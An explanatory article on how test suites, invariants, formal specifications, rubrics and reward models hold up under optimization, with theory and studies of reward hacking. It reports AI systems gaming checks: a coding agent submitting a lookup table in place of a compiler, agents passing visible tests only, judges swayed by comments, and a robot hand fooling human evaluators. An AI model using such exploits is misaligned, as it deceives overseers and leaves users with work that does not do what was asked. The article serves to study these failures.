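# Which forms of specification hold up best under sustained optimization pressure

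## What does it mean for a specification to hold up under optimization?

A specification defines success for an optimizer, which is a process that searches for good outputs. A programmer might use a test suite, and someone training an AI system might use a reward function or a second model that scores answers. The intended goal is what the specification's author actually wanted, and the specification captures as much of that goal as its author managed to put into checkable form. The checker, which many papers call the "verifier", is the program, model or person that applies the specification to each output.

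A strong search often finds differences between the specification and the goal that a weak search would usually miss. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects around 60 cases of systems that met the letter of an objective but missed its purpose. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. An output that scores well without meeting the intended goal is an exploit, and producing one is called "reward hacking" or "specification gaming".

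### One function, five specifications

Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts lists of numbers. Given any list, it should return the same numbers in ascending order, quickly enough to be useful. The programmer could write down these requirements in at least five ways.

The simplest specification is a set of examples, such as three test cases that pair [3, 1, 2] with [1, 2, 3], [5, 4] with [4, 5], and [9, 7, 8] with [7, 8, 9]. The checker runs the function on each input and compares the results. A lookup table that stores those three answers and returns every other list unchanged will pass. This is a false accept, which means that the checker passes an output that fails the intended goal. Much larger test suites have also accepted lookup tables. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build whole systems against visible tests. When asked to write a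 C compiler, OpenAI's Codex ran the public test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and submitted the table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

An invariant is a property that every correct output must have, and a checker can test for it without knowing the correct answer. For sorting, an obvious invariant is that the output is in ascending order. The checker can test this on as many random lists as it has time for, so the lookup table soon fails. But an empty list also passes, because it counts as being in order. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an example from MIT Lincoln Labs, where researchers tried out GenProg, a tool that repairs faulty programs by evolving patches for them. They gave it a buggy sorting program and tests of whether the output was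 in order. GenProg bypassed the sorting code, so that the program always returned an empty list.

A formal specification is a mathematical statement of required behaviour, and a proof can establish that a program meets it on all inputs. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of an online textbook on program verification, gives the standard specification for sorting. A function f is a correct sorting algorithm if, for every list L, f(L) is sorted and f(L) is a permutation of L. The permutation clause rules out a function that always returns the empty list, and the words "for every list" rule out a finite lookup table. A program can still meet the specification and perform badly in ways it doesn't cover, such as speed. A function that tries every possible ordering until it finds a sorted one satisfies the definition, though a list of 20 distinct numbers has more than two quintillion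 orderings.

According to the textbook, nobody can prove that a specification is the right one, because the real requirement is an informal idea in somebody's head. It recommends stating the property in two different ways and proving the two equivalent. This catches wording mistakes, but both versions can omit the same thing. Formal statements can also be far weaker than they look. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a packing problem whose formal contract required only that the answer not be negative.

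The programmer could instead write a rubric, a list of criteria in ordinary language, such as that the function handles empty lists and duplicates, uses an efficient algorithm, and is readable to a colleague. A judge, which is a language model that checks outputs against written criteria, usually applies the rubric. Rubrics can cover qualities like readability that are very hard to state formally. But the judge typically reads the code without proving anything about it, so a comment claiming that a broken loop works may be enough for the judge to accept the code.

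With a reward model, nobody writes criteria at all. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and a model learns from their choices to give any answer a score. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual method. If the model gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer 1 is

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

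and training adjusts the model to make the choices people really made as probable as possible. Only the difference between scores enters the formula. Adding 100 to every score would change no prediction, so no particular score means "this function sorts correctly". If the people comparing sorting functions tended to like long, well-commented ones, the model may have learned to reward length and comments. A lecture that accompanies the book, RLHF Book's *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, describes what optimizers do with such habits: they produce verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well and help no more than before.

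### What does the optimizing

The simplest optimizer is best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n answers, the checker scores them, and the highest-scoring answer is kept. The model doesn't change, but the method can compete with training. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that on WebGPT, a question-answering system that browsed the web, best-of-64 beat the version trained by reinforcement learning.

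Reinforcement learning changes the model being trained, which researchers call the policy and treat as a probability distribution over outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a language model to follow requests, then collect human comparisons and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they have the policy generate answers and adjust it to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually subtracting a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced under that name, uses the same process but replaces the reward model with a function that checks the answer. For example, a mathematics answer earns a fixed reward if it matches the known solution and zero otherwise.

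Evolutionary search copies a population of candidates with random changes, scores each with a "fitness function", and breeds the next generation from the high scorers. GenProg's fitness function was the number of tests a program passed. In newer systems, a language model proposes the changes. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) defines an evolutionary coding agent by four parts: a task with an executable evaluator, an archive of candidate programs, one or more language models that rewrite them, and a rule for choosing which programs feed the next round. AlphaEvolve, the system behind *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), fits this description, and its users typically supply the evaluator.

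A fuzzer keeps the program fixed and searches over inputs. It generates enormous numbers of them, often by altering earlier inputs that reached new parts of the code, and looks for one that causes a crash or breaks an invariant. A fuzzer that checked only for ascending order would almost immediately find an input on which the three-entry lookup table fails, but it would never find one for the function that returns the empty list.

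Coding agents are language models that write files, run commands, read the test results and try again. Zhao and colleagues ran their agents inside an outer loop that selects which version of the code to develop further, and this loop caused much of the failure in the compiler case. Earlier in that run, the agent had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The loop replaced it with the lookup table because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

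### Measuring optimization pressure

Optimization pressure is how hard the optimizer searches. The crudest measures are counts of samples, training steps or queries to the checker. For language models, researchers often prefer a measure of how far the search has moved the distribution of outputs. This is the KL divergence between the optimized policy π and the starting policy π₀:

KL(π‖π₀) = average over y drawn from π of [ln π(y) − ln π₀(y)].

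The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π gives more probability to outputs that π₀ rarely produces. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. In an example from OpenAI, an optimizer keeps sampling until an output lands in some chosen set, and the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the chance that a single sample lands there. Ten nats then corresponds to sampling until an event with about a 1 in 22,000 chance per try occurs.

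For best-of-n there is a formula. Rank the starting policy's outputs by score, and let u be the fraction of them that score below a given output, so that u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for an ordinary sample. The best of n samples has u below t only if all n do, which has probability tⁿ. The winner's u therefore has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of that density gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

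At n = 1,000 this comes to about 5.9 nats, and at n = 60,000 to about 10. Taking sixty times as many samples adds only about four nats, which is why researchers use reinforcement learning when they want to apply strong optimization pressure.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. The derivation above assumes that the n samples are all different. If a model has just two possible answers, each with probability one half, best-of-n can at most always pick the better one, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. The formula is accurate when every output is very improbable, as with long passages of text, and n is not too large. It can badly overstate the optimization pressure for a question with a handful of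 likely answers.

KL divergence also fails as a common measure of how much pressure different optimizers apply. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran best-of-n and reinforcement learning against the same kind of reward model and found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL to produce similar gains and similar overoptimization. Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy, and its divergence grows with the logarithm of n. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from where the previous one ended, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence comes from changes that don't affect the reward model's score, which raise KL without adding optimization pressure. A small, well-aimed change, on the other hand, can alter behaviour a great deal while barely raising KL. The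 two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them by reward model score instead.

Researchers seldom report a KL figure for evolutionary search or coding agents, and instead count generations, model calls or search steps. Nobody knows how to convert between nats of KL, generations and steps. Comparisons between forms of specification are therefore safest when the optimizer stays the same. Across optimizers, the shape of the curve is more informative than the point where it turns.

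These counts also don't reflect the optimizer's skill. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a good algorithm may find an intricate exploit of a slight error in the specification, while a poorer algorithm may miss the exploit and end up closer to what the designer meant.

### Proxy and reference scores

Researchers cannot detect an exploit from a rising score alone, because exploits also raise the score. They therefore keep a proxy score for the optimizer to raise and a stricter reference score that they use only to measure what the search achieved. The optimizer must never have access to the reference score, because it would then optimize for that score too.

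For test suites, the reference is a set of held-out tests. The visible tests in *SpecBench* exercise features separately, so an agent building a database sees one test for joining tables and another for grouping rows. The held-out tests combine those features in a single query but require nothing beyond the written task description. *SpecBench* measures exploitation as the difference between the visible and held-out pass rates.

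For reward models, the natural reference is human judgement, which is expensive to collect in bulk. Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and optimized against a proxy alone. They could then use the gold score to measure how much of the improvement was real at every level of optimization pressure.

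Each of these references is itself an imperfect specification. The gold model stands in for people but shares an architecture with the proxies, so it may miss failures that a person would notice. Held-out tests are finite, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a small gap does not prove a program correct. People make mistakes too. In one case Krakovna and colleagues describe, a simulated robot hand fooled its human evaluators by hovering between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp.

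A large gap between visible and hidden test scores can also reflect limited ability at least as much as a loophole. One database in *SpecBench* passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, not because of a trick but because the agent had built each feature separately and the features did not work together. This is still an exploit by the definition used here, since the output scored well and missed the goal. Inspection of the programs showed that such cases were far more common than deliberate cheating.

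### Rising, levelling off and falling

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the strictest meaning of "holding up". It calls a proxy unhackable if no change that raises the proxy reward can ever lower the true one. In its example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally to the owner. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable in this setting. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, and the owner would rather have the two rooms. Small examples like the two-room reward become hackable once the policy can mix its actions at random in any proportion. The only unhackable proxies are then a constant reward, which is useless, and one that ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does.

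Almost every practical specification fails that standard. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that the standard is too restrictive to be useful, and that only cases where the true reward falls below a set threshold should count as reward hacking. Most experiments measure failure by degree, plotting the reference score as optimization pressure grows.

In the best case, the true score keeps rising, which can happen even with an inaccurate specification. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the true score still rises, only more slowly than the proxy. But the kind of error matters a great deal. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart*, when very large errors are not rare enough, some policies reach arbitrarily high proxy scores while doing no better than the model they started from.

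The reference score may instead level off, which can happen for different reasons. When Gao and colleagues added a penalty on KL divergence, the gold score leveled off earlier, but at any given divergence it was the same as without the penalty. The plateau was no evidence of a more robust reward model, because the penalty had stopped the policy from changing. A plateau can also occur because the proxy score has reached its maximum. Once a sorting function passes all three of its tests, a better one would score no higher.

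Overoptimization is the stage at which the reference score falls while the proxy score keeps climbing. Gao and colleagues saw this when they optimized hard enough against their learned reward models, and the gold score rose, peaked and declined. The amount of optimization needed to reach the peak is a reasonable measure of how well the specification held up, at least for one optimizer. In OpenAI's early work on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically go to about 10 nats before the true objective began to drop. Skalse and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which the true reward rose along with the proxy for a while and then suddenly collapsed, so a curve that is still rising is weak evidence of what a slightly harder search would find.

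## Why does optimizing an imperfect specification go wrong?

The kind of error in the specification determines whether the reference score keeps rising, levels off or falls. Researchers have worked out several cases mathematically, starting with a checker that can only pass or fail an output.

### Pass/fail checkers

Suppose a language model produces correct outputs at rate p, and the checker passes all of them. The model also produces false accepts at rate q. The checker then passes a fraction p + q of all outputs, and the wrong share of what it passes is

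q / (p + q).

If a checker has q = 0.01, one output in a hundred is wrong but accepted. When the model solves a task 10% of the time, about 9% of accepted outputs are wrong, but when it solves a task only once in a thousand tries, 91% are wrong. The checker makes mistakes at the same rate on both tasks, but the harder one produces too few correct outputs to outnumber them. For only 10% of accepted outputs on the harder task to be wrong, the checker could accept a wrong output only about once in every 9,000 outputs.

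Drawing more samples doesn't change this share. On the hard task, 400 samples give a 99% chance that at least one passes, but whichever one passes is still wrong 91% of the time. Sampling does raise the chance of a correct answer from 0.1% to 9%, and that chance can never fall below its starting value, since p/(p + q) is at least p. The harm is that wrong answers now pass, whereas most of them used to fail visibly.

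Reinforcement learning and evolutionary search can do worse, because they change p and q themselves. A trick for fooling a test suite may work on thousands of tasks, while solving one hard problem may help little with the next. If so, training raises q faster than p, and the share of passing solutions that are wrong grows as the search continues.

### Graded scores with well-behaved errors

Reward models and many rubrics give graded scores, so the optimizer can keep looking for a higher one. In the simplest model of such a score, the proxy is X + Z, where X is how well the output meets the intended goal and Z is an error unrelated to X. Suppose both are normally distributed with an average of zero. The best estimate of X from the proxy is then a straight line, whose slope is the covariance of X with the proxy divided by the variance of the proxy. Because Z is independent of X, that covariance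 is just Var(X), and the variance of the proxy is Var(X) + Var(Z). So for an output with proxy score c,

expected goal = c · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the goal and the error both have variance 1, the slope is one half. The best of 10 samples then has an average proxy score of about 2.2 and an average true value of 1.1. For the best of 1,000, the averages are about 4.6 and 2.3, so the true value and its shortfall from the proxy score have both roughly doubled. Tripling the variance of the error reduces the slope from one half to one quarter, and the best of 1,000 then has an average true value of about 1.6 despite a proxy score of 6.5. The slope is positive however noisy the proxy is, so more optimization always helps.

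This model therefore cannot explain overoptimization. Gao and colleagues derived the formula and proved an approximate version for small bounded errors, and they drew the same conclusion from their experiments. Their gold scores fell, so the errors in their reward models must have had a different distribution or depended on the outputs.

### Heavy-tailed and dependent errors

A random quantity is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, as with a power law. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that when the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, another policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the starting policy is arbitrarily small.

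Suppose the starting policy produces an output with a proxy score above x with probability 1/x³. Now suppose the policy is changed so that one output in 100,000 is drawn from those scoring above a million, and the rest are drawn as before. This adds at least 10 to the average proxy score, but the KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.0003 nats. If the goal itself is light-tailed, its average barely moves, because so few outputs are affected. A KL penalty offers almost no protection, because the policy has hardly changed. If the probability had been e⁻ˣ, which is not heavy-tailed, the same change would have produced a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

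"Catastrophic" here means only that the optimization achieves nothing. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the problem, where over-optimizing a measure is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which form occurs.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* finds the opposite when errors are light-tailed and independent. If the goal has no upper limit, its expected value grows without limit as the developer relaxes the KL penalty. The outcome therefore depends on which kind of error real reward models have. The researchers tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored tens of thousands of sampled texts and searched directly for token strings with extreme scores. The scores mostly looked close to normally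 distributed. Using the best string from the search 1% of the time would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. This is evidence against heavy tails in those two models, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

That leaves dependence between the error and the goal, which the researchers think is the likelier explanation for overoptimization. Their counterexample shows that a little dependence is enough. In it, the goal is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. Outputs with a true value between −1 and 1 get a normally distributed error with standard deviation 2, and all others get no error. The proxy is correct on average at every level of quality, and no error is heavy-tailed. An output with a proxy score of 10 could have a true value of 10, which is ten standard deviations above the mean, but it is vastly more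 likely to be a mediocre output with an error of about five standard deviations. However high the optimizer sets its threshold, the average true value of the outputs it selects gets no higher than about 1.

One remedy is to cap the score, since a bounded score cannot have a heavy tail. Capping has a drawback when the goal includes rare, enormous gains. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives the example of a stock-trading agent, which would disregard huge profits or losses if its reward were capped.

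### The four types of Goodhart effect

Researchers often discuss these failures as examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms.

Regressional Goodhart is the shortfall in the Gaussian model, where the selected option's true value tends to be lower than its proxy score. Selecting for a high proxy score also selects for errors that happen to raise the score. This affects every inexact measure, but on its own the effect is mild.

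Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization selects outputs unlike those used to check the proxy. The proxy may have been too simple from the start, like a straight line fitted to a short piece of a curve. Or the relationship between the proxy and the goal may change, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. Gao and colleagues expect this type to account for most of the decline in their experiments. For example, a reward model that has learned to favour length can push the optimizer towards answers far longer than any in the training data. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and notes that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

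In causal Goodhart, someone raises the measure through an action that doesn't advance the goal. Test scores normally reflect learning, but a teacher who alters the scores produces no learning.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India, where a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed cobras. The compiler built from a lookup table fits this pattern, since rewarding the agent for passing tests led it to pass them without compiling. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see this type in 2022, because their models were too weak for it, but they warned that their scaling laws might break down once models became capable enough.

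Several types of failure often occur together, and they call for different remedies. For instance, more data of the same kind reduces random error but does little when the optimizer has moved to cases the data doesn't cover.

### Is any imperfect proxy completely safe?

Unhackability, as Skalse and colleagues defined it, is a guarantee that holds whatever path the optimizer takes. To state it exactly, write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the average total reward that a policy π earns under two reward functions. The two are hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

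J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" calls a proxy reward unhackable if switching to a policy that scores higher on the proxy never lowers the true reward. Its central theorem is that, when policies can act at random, the only useful unhackable proxy is one that ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does.

In the cleaning robot example, a proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but it becomes hackable if the robot can clean a room with some probability. Cleaning the attic and kitchen earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 2. Switching to cleaning the attic for certain and the bedroom one time in ten raises the proxy reward to 1.1 but lowers the true reward to 1.1.

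The general result follows from a short argument when policies can flip a coin at the start and remember how it landed. An unhackable pair of rewards shares a best policy and a worst policy, which can be mixed by following the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise. Any other policy π ties with the mixture at some λ = α under the first reward and at some λ = β under the second. If α and β differed, one reward would rank a mixture with λ between them above π and the other would rank it below, making the pair hackable. So α always equals β, and both rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that look only at the current state.

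Ignoring bad policies doesn't help, because the theorem still applies to the set of all policies that come close to the best proxy score. It does not apply to finite sets of policies, where a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a pair of policies as evidence of hackability even when no optimizer would move from one to the other. A dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change while leaving the dishes dirty, which makes the dishwashing reward hackable, but nobody needs to worry that training will reach that policy. The theorem shows that almost every proxy has some exploit, but this doesn't guarantee that hacking will happen or give a reason to favour one form of specification over another. That choice depends mainly on how likely an optimizer is to reach the exploits.

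### Why the true reward rises before it falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric answer. It describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. In a finite environment, the achievable combinations of these frequencies form a solid with flat faces. Every reward function is a direction in that space, and a policy earns more reward the further it lies in that direction.

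Optimizing a proxy is like walking across a flat room where the true reward increases to the east and the proxy increases to the north-east. An optimizer that starts in the middle and walks north-east raises both rewards until it hits a wall that runs north-north-west. It can still increase the proxy by sliding along the wall, but this takes it west, so the true reward falls. The walls represent the limits of what any policy can do. Away from them, the optimizer can improve both rewards, but at a wall, further proxy gains may require giving up some true reward. Each new wall changes the optimizer's direction again, so the true reward is more likely to fall as optimization continues. This is less likely when the angle between the two rewards is small.

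Karwowski and colleagues measured how often this happens by generating thousands of small environments with random true and proxy rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. That figure depends on how they sampled the rewards, so it doesn't estimate how often this would happen with carefully written specifications, but it does show that decline is neither rare nor inevitable.

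The geometry also gives a stopping rule. Given an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, the optimizer stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below a threshold set by that angle. In the experiments, this prevented every decline in the true reward. It also gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because the optimizer stops as soon as any true reward within the permitted angle could start to fall. If the developer underestimates the angle, the rule no longer guarantees that the true reward won't decline.

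### What the specification leaves out

Many specifications are accurate but incomplete. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with several attributes that a person values, limited resources to divide among them, and a proxy that covers only some of them. They prove that if optimization settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it and use the freed resources to improve something the proxy covers.

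Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, no attribute can fall below zero, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. As the optimizer shifts resources towards those two, the total can rise to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. But the proxy is only 10 at that point, and the optimizer can raise it to 14.1 by driving diversity and well-being to zero. The total is then also 14.1, which is less than at the start.

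Losses can become arbitrarily large if the attributes omitted from the specification can fall far enough and no amount of the specified ones makes up for them. This result depends on the attributes competing for resources. If keeping an omitted attribute uses no resources, optimization creates no pressure to destroy or preserve it.

Including the wrong thing in a specification can be as harmful as leaving something out, even when the error looks small. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an environment where reaching the goal gives a large reward M, after which the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy reward is correct except that it also gives M/20 for being at an intermediate step towards the goal. The agent can collect M/20 there repeatedly, which adds up to more than a rare reward of M, so it never goes on to the goal.

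### Large outcome spaces

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study objectives that score only outcomes and are fixed before the agent learns about its environment. They compare two agents. One acts at random, which usually achieves nothing and does little harm. The other is highly capable and pursues an arbitrary objective, so it rearranges the world to suit that objective, which is usually far worse. The paper calls performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold between the two agents' levels. Their later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), describes such performance as undoing benefits that past human activity has produced.

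Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information about human preferences that a safe proxy must contain:

bits needed ≥ (1/a) · D(v‖u).

Here *a* is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The safety threshold is *v*, and *u* is roughly the value of pursuing an arbitrary objective. *D* is the KL divergence between two coin flips that come up heads with probabilities *v* and *u*. The factor 1/*a* appears because any one safe outcome a designer identifies may be unreachable in the real environment, so the designer needs a long list of alternatives.

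With v = 0.5, u = 0.001 and a = 0.000001, the bound is about four million bits. A comparison between two answers carries at most one bit, so at least four million comparisons would be needed. That is a lot, but not impossible. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figures to be far larger. For a coding agent that runs a company's software, they suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

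These results depend heavily on their assumptions. The basic theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome provides no information about any other, so an agent told that a blackout is bad in one city learns nothing about blackouts in another. A second theorem lets the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that the required information could still be enormous, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work. The theorems also assume that the agent fully maximizes its objective. The researchers prove that under milder optimization, even a proxy containing very little information can improve on doing nothing.

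Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use a similar model to find how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. The true values of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, f is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt and K is the permitted KL divergence in nats, the average gain is at most

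σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2fM)}).

With 300,000 comparisons and f = 0.001, the data term is about 6.4 nats, and no policy can gain more than 3.6 standard deviations. Allowing more than 6.4 nats of divergence doesn't raise this limit, and doubling the data raises it only to 3.8. The formula limits the gain but doesn't predict a decline. It implies, however, that optimization pressure should grow only with the logarithm of the data.

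### What the theory predicts for each form

A test suite has a maximum score, so the proxy stops rising once every test passes. The danger then depends on whether the first passing program the optimizer finds is correct. On easy tasks it usually will be. As tasks get harder, p falls and incorrect programs should make up a larger share of those that pass, especially if the optimizer has access to the tests and can target them.

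Invariants are also pass/fail, but a checker that tests them on fresh random inputs leaves little room for memorized answers. The likely exploits are outputs that satisfy the invariant trivially, such as an empty list when the invariant only requires the output to be sorted. An invariant should hold up well when satisfying it is about as hard as doing the task, and badly when satisfying it is much easier.

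For a formal specification with a sound proof checker, q is zero for the stated property. A longer search therefore cannot find a program that violates that property and still passes, as it can with a finite test suite. The remaining false accepts all come from requirements that nobody stated. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument suggests that omitting a requirement will do harm when meeting it makes a proof harder to get. For example, a slow sorting function may be easier to prove correct than a fast one, so an optimizer rewarded only for proofs would tend to produce slow functions.

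Rubrics omit some criteria, and the judge applying them makes errors that depend on the text it reads. This dependence violates the assumption behind the reassuring Gaussian result and lets a capable optimizer write text that exploits the judge's errors. Most rubrics have a maximum score, so the proxy score should level off, but true quality may fall before then as the optimizer sacrifices whatever the rubric omits.

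Learned reward models seem the most vulnerable to over-optimization. Their scores usually have no upper limit, so there is always a higher score to optimize for, and their errors are probably worst on outputs unlike the training data, which is where optimization leads. Theory predicts that true quality rises and then falls as optimization continues, and that it peaks later when the reward model has more training data. It does not predict how many nats of optimization a particular reward model can take before quality starts to fall.

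## How well do test cases hold up?

A set of test cases specifies a program's behaviour only on the inputs it contains. A program that reads ten bits and answers yes or no has 1,024 possible inputs. If the tests cover 100 of them, the program can give either answer on the other 924, so 2⁹²⁴ different functions pass every test, and only one of them is correct on every input. Real programs have far more possible inputs, so a test suite usually covers a negligible fraction of them.

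Test suites work reasonably well for human programmers, because someone trying to solve the problem seldom writes a wrong function that happens to pass. But an optimizer rewarded only for passing gets the same reward for such a function as for a correct one.

### Repairs that passed the tests

Automated program repair provided early evidence of this. The developers of GenProg, the repair tool whose sorting program returned empty lists, reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in C programs. Qi, Long and colleagues checked the patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015) and found correct ones for only two of the bugs.

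For 37 of the 55 bugs, none of GenProg's patches produced the right outputs on the tests. Some of the test scripts checked only that the program finished with exit code 0, which normally signals success, and ignored its output. Of the 110 patches that did produce the right outputs, 104 had the same effect as a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or returning early from a function. Deleting the code that a failing test exercises can make the test pass, and if no other test uses that code, the tests won't detect the loss. Some of these patches removed useful features or introduced security holes. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that could only remove functionality. Kali found patches that produced the right outputs for 27 bugs, compared with 18 for GenProg, and correct patches for three bugs, compared with two for GenProg.

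Better tests did not lead GenProg to correct patches. When the researchers added tests that exposed each wrong patch and ran the tool again, it produced no patches at all. The new tests ruled out the wrong patches, but GenProg could hardly ever produce a correct one. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) reports a similar result on 224 other bugs, where adding automatically generated tests changed the patches but was not effective at correcting the wrong ones.

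*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) measured how far such patches fall short, using 998 buggy programs from a beginners' programming course. Each assignment had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements, and the researchers generated most of the other automatically so that it exercised every branch of a correct solution. The repair tool GenProg fixed programs using the instructor's tests, and its median patch passed 75% of the generated ones. Patches were better when GenProg had more of the instructor's tests to work with. But if a program already passed most of its tests, a repair was as likely to introduce a fault as to fix one.

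The source of the tests also mattered. Patches built against the generated tests did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches built against the instructor's tests did on the generated ones, even though the generated tests covered every branch. The students' own fixes also overfitted, and the tools did no worse than the students. The students had never seen the tests and knew only how many their program passed.

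### Building whole systems against tests

Today's coding agents can write programs that GenProg could never have found. *SpecBench*, by Zhao and colleagues, gave them 30 tasks, ranging from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines of code in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (110,000 lines). Each task has an average of 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones. Almost every agent scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code, for example, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones under all three outer search loops tested.

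Larger projects had larger gaps. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. However, size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to interactions between features, which increase faster in number than the features do: ten features form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. The number of tests may also matter. The short tasks had 53 visible tests on average and the long ones 54, although the long ones needed about nine times as much code. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the gap would grow if developers wrote more tests for larger projects.

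Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one. Typical gaps persisted throughout the search, and the most severe ones often grew, because a longer search has more chances to find a program that does well only on the visible tests.

An earlier study by the same team, printed as an appendix to *SpecBench*, shows this more clearly. Agents tried to speed up small routines that run on graphics chips. They could see how fast each routine ran in isolation, while the hidden score measured the training speed of a whole model that used it. After 10 steps, the share of tasks where the visible score improved was 26 percentage points higher than the share where the hidden score improved. After 100 steps, the gap was 58 points. Some routines may have become faster, but not by enough to speed up the whole model. Still, the gap grew with more optimization, as Goodhart's law would predict.

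### Exploitation or lack of ability?

Zhao and colleagues treat any gap as a sign that the agent has gamed the tests, since the hidden ones add no new requirements. But the hidden tests are also harder. If each feature of a program works 90% of the time, independently of the others, a test that needs four features at once will pass only 66% of the time. This 24-point gap would appear even if the agent had never seen the visible tests. The finding that weaker models have larger gaps also fits this explanation.

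One of their experiments helps to separate missing incentives from lack of ability. They expanded the visible set with tests that combined features and left the hidden set unchanged. On the SQL database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could already make the features work together but had lacked the incentive. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, as the agent struggled to satisfy more tests at once. On several other tasks, the gap barely changed. Missing incentives explain much of the gap on some tasks, and lack of ability probably explains more of it on others.

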